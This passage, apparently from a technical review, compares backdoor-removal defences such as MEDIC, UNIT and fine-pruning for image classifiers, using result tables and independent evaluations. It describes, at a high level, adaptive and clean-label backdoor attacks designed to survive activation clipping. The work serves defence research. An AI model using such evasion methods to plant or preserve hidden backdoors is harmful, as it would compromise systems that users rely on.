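| Trojan | 2.2% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
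| Reflection | 6.6% | 23.9% | 74.8% | 8.0% |
| Instagram filter | 5.0% | 12.0% | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| DFST | 4.0% | 8.6% | 76.6% | 34.8% |
| Adap-Blend | 15.0% | 39.9% | 78.7% | 57.8% |
| Average | 5.6% | 15.2% | 52.8% | 18.6% |

The 3.2% average that Cheng and colleagues report for clipping covers all fourteen attacks in their main comparison, whereas the other averages cover these six. On the same six attacks, the ASR after clipping is still about a third of the ASR after zeroing, and clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher. Zeroing removes more of the signal, but it also does more harm to any clean image that exceeds a bound. The accuracy limit therefore probably keeps the bounds looser for zeroing, which would explain why more of the backdoor remains.

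The results by layer suggest where each backdoor operates. Bounds in the first two layers are enough to remove backdoors triggered by simple stickers, but those triggered by reflections and filters require bounds in later layers. DFST retains much of its effect unless the bounds cover every layer, as does Adap-Blend, an attack that makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network.

How well UNIT works also depends on the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. On BadNets models with six common functions that have no upper limit, the remaining ASR was between 0.8% and 1.6%. With sigmoid and tanh, it was 5.3% and 6.0%, although Cheng and colleagues state that it was below 1.6% in all cases. Neither function can output more than 1, so a trigger has less room to push activations above the clean range. Tanh can also carry a signal through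 strongly negative activations, which an upper bound doesn't limit. A backdoor doesn't need unlimited activations, since the backdoors in both networks worked almost perfectly before the repair.

Cheng and colleagues designed UNIT for convolutional networks, but they also tried it on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They ran a single test, using BadNets, one of the easiest triggers. Bounding the activations in each attention layer cut the backdoor's ASR from 100% to 5.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 95.2%.

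### Attacks designed to survive clipping

Cheng and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks, all based on BadNets:

- The first trains the model to give clean and triggered images similar activations. At the strongest setting, the measured difference was about 74 times smaller than without this training, but UNIT still reduced the ASR to about 1%.
- The second makes the trigger work only on images of one class, so that the backdoor depends partly on ordinary features. UNIT left an ASR between 0% and 4.4% across five pairs of classes.
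- The third makes the backdoor respond only to a precise version of the trigger. UNIT left an ASR of about 1%.

The first result is surprisingly good for a method that relies on the difference between clean and triggered activations. Cheng and colleagues explain that UNIT can clip even slightly raised activations, but the chessboard results show that this doesn't always work. The attack may instead have reduced the difference across the network as a whole but left large differences in a few neurons, which the bounds could still remove.

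None of the three attackers takes the bounds into account during training. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who does, by repeatedly estimating the bounds that MMAC would set and training the model to keep the activations of triggered images below them. As they strengthened this constraint, the ASR that remained after MMAC rose from 2.5% to 53%. The model's clean accuracy before any defence also fell from 90% to 78%, which could make a user suspicious. With a weaker constraint, the model kept 88.7% accuracy and the remaining ASR was 16%. MMAC sets its bounds differently from UNIT, but both methods depend on triggered images producing activations above the bounds, so UNIT needs a similar test.

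### Newer clean-label attacks

UNIT does much worse against NARCISSUS and COMBAT, two recent clean-label attacks. It reduced the ASR of NARCISSUS only from 95.5% to 38.0%, and that of COMBAT from 88.7% to 48.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points in both cases, almost twice the permitted drop. The five other recent methods that Cheng and colleagues tried left the ASR even higher, at 41.5% or more on NARCISSUS and 50.9% or more on COMBAT.

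Correct labels alone don't explain the failure, because UNIT reduced the success rates of two older clean-label attacks to 1.1% and 1.7%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that clean and triggered activations differ too little in the new attacks for UNIT's bounds to separate them. They publish no activation measurements for either attack, but the chessboard trigger defeated MM-BM in the same way.

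## Do MEDIC and UNIT beat fine-pruning, and what accuracy do they cost?

In their developers' tests, MEDIC and UNIT both removed more of the backdoors than fine-pruning did, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Fine-pruning did about as well on the easier attacks, so the size of the advantage depends on which attacks the researchers chose and how they trained the backdoored models.

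### MEDIC's results

Xu and colleagues compared MEDIC with five other methods on nine backdoors. Seven were in CIFAR-10 models, for which the defender had 5% of the training data. The polygon and filter backdoors were in models trained on larger sets of street images, for which she had 0.5%. The researchers ran each repair five times, and the table gives the average attack success rate (ASR):

| Attack | Before removal | Fine-pruning | Best of the other four | MEDIC |
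|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 100% | 99.6% | 69.9% (ANP) | 16.8% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 94.5% | 41.9% | 55.8% (NAD) | 1.5% |
| BadNets | 100% | 5.1% | 2.3% (ANP) | 3.6% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 5.7% | 4.6% (MCR) | 6.2% |
| Warping | 96.5% | 4.7% | 4.4% (MCR) | 3.7% |
| Polygon | 99.9% | 47.9% | 19.4% (NAD) | 13.2% |
| Instagram filter | 100% | 56.6% | 19.5% (ANP) | 17.8% |
| Ordinary objects | 79.3% | 36.4% | 9.4% (MCR) | 7.1% |
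| Optimised trigger | 98.5% | 77.7% | 24.4% (ANP) | 4.3% |

Xu and colleagues report that MEDIC lowered the ASR by 79.5 points on average, while fine-pruning lowered it by 41.9 and ANP, the best of the other methods, by 53.8. Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points with MEDIC, 2.1 with fine-pruning and 4.5 with ANP. These averages match their table only if the warping attack is left out. Over all nine attacks, the ASR fell by 81.0 points with MEDIC, 47.5 with fine-pruning and 58.0 with ANP, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1, 2.1 and 4.3 points respectively.

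MEDIC's accuracy is close to fine-pruning's partly because Xu and colleagues adjusted τ to make it comparable. The meaningful difference is in ASR, and it comes from six of the nine attacks. On the other three (BadNets, reflection and warping), fine-pruning left an ASR below 6%, and several methods did slightly better than MEDIC on BadNets and reflection.

MEDIC was also more consistent. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of fine-pruning's ASR was 24 points on SIG and 19 points on the polygon attack, while MEDIC's never exceeded 5 points. This matters to a defender who repairs a model once and can't measure the ASR afterwards.

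### How the attacker's training affects the comparison

The backdoors in these tests were unusually hard to remove because Xu and colleagues used data augmentation when training the backdoored models. Augmentation means randomly altering the training images, for example by resizing and cropping them. The researchers repeated three attacks without it, though they still used it during removal. The table gives the remaining ASR with and without augmentation during the attack:

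| Attack | Fine-pruning: with, without | MCR: with, without | MEDIC: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 99.6%, 11.2% | 90.3%, 5.9% | 16.8%, 5.1% |
| SIG | 41.9%, 4.0% | 56.3%, 0.5% | 1.5%, 5.1% |
| BadNets | 5.1%, 3.6% | 2.7%, 2.9% | 3.6%, 3.6% |

Without augmentation, fine-pruning nearly matched MEDIC. On SIG, it had a slightly lower ASR than MEDIC and higher clean accuracy (82.1% versus 79.5%). Mode connectivity repair had the lowest average ASR of the three methods.

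MEDIC's large advantage on these attacks therefore depends on augmentation. But an attacker has good reason to use augmentation even if she isn't thinking about defences, because the models trained with it were 3 to 7 points more accurate on clean images, and a customer is more likely to accept an accurate model.

### UNIT's results

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT and seven other methods on fourteen backdoors, all in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Every method had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before removal, the models averaged 94.26% clean accuracy and 98.39% ASR.

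| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR | Attacks with more than 10% ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90.57% | 28.37% | 8 |
| Fine-pruning | 89.67% | 20.22% | 6 |
| NAD | 90.85% | 12.92% | 5 |
| ANP | 91.01% | 27.31% | 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.36% | 18.80% | 5 |
| I-BAU | 90.02% | 24.36% | 8 |
| SEAM | 91.48% | 8.08% | 5 |
| UNIT | 91.77% | 3.20% | 1 |

UNIT had the best average on both measures. Fine-pruning's results varied widely between attacks. It left ASR below 4% on seven of the fourteen attacks, but at 85% on reflection and 82% on the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image.

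SEAM came closest to UNIT. Almost all of the gap between them comes from five attacks: clean-label, reflection, Trojan, DFST and Adap-Blend. On the other nine, SEAM left an average ASR of 2.4% and UNIT 1.8%.

Other methods did better than UNIT on four attacks:

- Neural Cleanse left a lower ASR on BadNets and on ISSBA, which adds an invisible trigger tailored to each image.
- SEAM and fine-pruning left a lower ASR on SIG.
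- Five methods left a lower ASR on WaNet, the warping attack. ANP did best, with 0.6% against UNIT's 2.4%.

All of these gaps are under 2 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the WaNet result to its triggers, which vary between images and resemble natural features, and so change the activations less distinctively.

The choice of attacks affects UNIT's average too. The fourteen attacks don't include NARCISSUS and COMBAT, two recent clean-label attacks that UNIT defended against poorly. Adding them would raise its average ASR from 3.2% to 8.2%.

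Fine-pruning did much worse when the attacker poisoned fewer training images. In the main tests, she poisoned 10% of them. Cheng and colleagues also tried 1% and 0.1%, which is about 50 images in CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Share poisoned | Fine-pruning | ANP | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 52.3% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 99.8% | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| Blended image | 1% | 29.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
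| Blended image | 0.1% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% |

With 10% poisoning, fine-pruning reduced the BadNets ASR to 3.5%. An attacker who controls training can choose how many images to poison, so this good result on the standard attack offers little reassurance.

### What the lost accuracy means

UNIT lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points on average and by 1.2 to 3.4 points on individual attacks. In the same tests, fine-pruning lowered it by 4.6 points. The drop with MEDIC varied more, from 0.8 points on the reflection and polygon attacks to 4.7 on BadNets.

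These losses look larger as error rates. UNIT raised the average error rate from 5.7% to 8.2%, so the repaired models made over 40% more mistakes on ordinary images. On the polygon attack, MEDIC lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 98.9%, which raised errors from 3 to 11 per 1,000 images. Fine-pruning had a similar effect, raising them to 13.

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor may pay this price for nothing. Cheng and colleagues measured the cost by applying UNIT to six clean models, which lost between 0.32 and 2.83 points of accuracy:

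| Clean model | Loss (points) | Accuracy before UNIT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 95.1% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 91.9% |
| ResNet-34 on GTSRB | 1.9 | 97.1% |
| DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | 1.7 | 74.8% |
| Wide ResNet on STL-10 | 0.4 | 69.8% |
| MobileNet on CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 67.7% |

UNIT tightens its bounds even when a model has no backdoor, so a clean model also tends to lose much of the permitted 2 points of accuracy. Xu and colleagues report no equivalent test of MEDIC.

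### How many clean images does the defender need?

More clean data helps both methods. When Xu and colleagues increased MEDIC's defence set from 5% to 10% of the training data, the average ASR across five attacks fell from 7.0% to 4.0%, and clean accuracy rose by about a point. ASR fell most for the clean-label attack, from 16.8% to 6.9%. They also tried smaller sets, and cloning preserved clean accuracy well with 2% of the data, but they didn't measure how much of the backdoor remained.

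Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT with much less data, using all fourteen attacks:

| Clean images | Share of training data | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR on Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 91.94% | 2.95% | 18.4% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 91.77% | 3.20% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 89.41% | 5.88% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 87.57% | 8.41% | 58.6% |

The average ASR stays fairly low even with 50 images, but UNIT can no longer control how much accuracy the model loses. Its usual 4:1 split leaves only about 10 images for validation, so measured accuracy moves in steps of 10 points and UNIT can't check a 2-point limit. The actual losses ranged from 1.8 points on the input-aware attack to 12.4 on LIRA, whose triggers are faint and specific to each image.

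Cheng and colleagues say defenders can usually find more clean images, for example on the internet. Those images may differ from the model's training images, whereas the images in this test came from CIFAR-10 itself.

Fine-pruning also severely reduces accuracy when the defender has few clean images, according to Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Expose Before You Defend*. They say the method fails because it doesn't accurately separate backdoor features from clean ones. Their alternative first makes the model forget the clean task, by increasing its errors on a few clean images, so that the backdoor features stand out. It then removes those features and restores the clean task, using about 1% of the data.

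### Running time

MEDIC usually takes about 15 minutes. It goes through the defence set 60 times, compared with 31 for fine-pruning, 100 for ANP and 240 for mode connectivity repair. A defender comparing several values of τ has to train a new copy for each one.

UNIT takes about 20 seconds on a ResNet-18, roughly as long as plain fine-tuning, and about a minute on the much larger ResNet-101. Adjusting the bounds only in key layers saves a quarter of that time. UNIT is clearly faster than MEDIC, although the two groups' timings aren't a controlled comparison.

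UNIT's bounds remain in the model, so they could also slow it down in use. Cheng and colleagues found that classifying 10,000 images took 2.86 seconds with UNIT and 2.79 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. MEDIC's copy needs no extra calculation.

### Why the results don't rank MEDIC against UNIT

UNIT's average ASR of 3.2% is lower than MEDIC's 8.2%, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test MEDIC, and the two papers differ in their networks, attacks and backdoor strength.

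Fine-pruning appears in both papers, so its results show how much the set-ups matter. The table gives the remaining ASR on the five kinds of attack that both groups tested on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Fine-pruning in the MEDIC tests | Fine-pruning in the UNIT tests | MEDIC | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 99.6% | 3.7% | 16.8% | 1.1% |
| SIG | 41.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| BadNets | 5.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
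| Reflection | 5.7% | 84.5% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Warping | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

Fine-pruning failed completely against the clean-label attack in one paper and almost removed it in the other. The results were reversed for the reflection attack. Before any defense, Xu and colleagues' reflection backdoor succeeded on only 34% of images, compared with 99% for Cheng and colleagues' version.

The difference on the clean-label attack may partly be due to how much each group pruned. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 6.9 points in the UNIT tests and 3.0 in the MEDIC tests. Cheng and colleagues also tuned the other methods to perform their best, and found that fine-pruning's results on this attack changed a lot with the pruning ratio and learning rate. A defender can't tune a method this way because she can't measure the ASR.

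A fair comparison would run both methods on the same backdoored models with the same clean images and allow each the same loss of accuracy.

### Independent evaluations

Two large evaluations by other researchers give reason to be cautious about claims that a method beats fine-pruning, although neither tested MEDIC or UNIT. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran 122,236 experiments with 16 removal methods. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning rates, and gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class.

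No other pruning method improved on fine-pruning's median results. Among the methods based on retraining, only two did better overall than plain fine-tuning, and both cost more clean accuracy:

- FT-SAM fine-tunes the model while seeking weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.
- SAU searches for altered images that the original model and the model under repair misclassify in the same way, then trains the latter to classify them correctly.

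Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since fine-pruning appeared in 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim. In their tests, defenders had less data than in the MEDIC and UNIT tests. On CIFAR-10, even 100 images per class is 2% of the training set.

The UNIT results also conflict with Cheng and colleagues' on poisoning rates. Cheng's group found that changing the rate between 1% and 10% made little difference to most methods, but in the UNIT tests, fine-pruning's ASR on BadNets rose from 3.5% to 52% over the same range. The sharp rise may therefore be specific to certain models or settings.

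The evaluation did include MM-BD, whose removal step clips activations much as UNIT does, and its median ASR was high. UNIT could do better because it sets its bounds differently, but the result suggests that clipping may work less reliably outside its developers' tests. Only Cheng and colleagues compared UNIT directly with either of the two leading methods, testing it against FT-SAM on five attacks. On the Instagram filter attack, for example, the ASR was 5.0% after UNIT and 9.9% after FT-SAM.

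In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. MEDIC and UNIT both rely mainly on CIFAR-10, and neither paper uses ImageNet-1K.

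Several defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet-1K. Models treated with NAD or I-BAU, for example, lost nearly all their clean accuracy. Only MetaSift kept accuracy high and reduced the ASR to almost zero. It works on the training data before training, so it can't help someone who receives only a finished model. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results.

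They also repeated one BadNets test ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half. Xu and colleagues report the variation between runs in their main results. Cheng and colleagues give a single figure for each attack, so it is harder to judge how reliably UNIT would work on another model.

Both papers also omit how often the repaired model correctly classifies images with the trigger, a measure Dunnett and colleagues consider essential. Suppose a model used to read a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, and after repair reads it as a right-turn sign. This counts as a successful defense under the ASR, but the car still doesn't stop. Dunnett and colleagues found that many methods with a low ASR, including FT-SAM and SAU, did poorly at classifying images with the trigger correctly.

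A low ASR doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* reports that five other removal methods achieved a low ASR, but the backdoors quickly returned when the repaired models were retrained on a small dataset that included a few images with the trigger.
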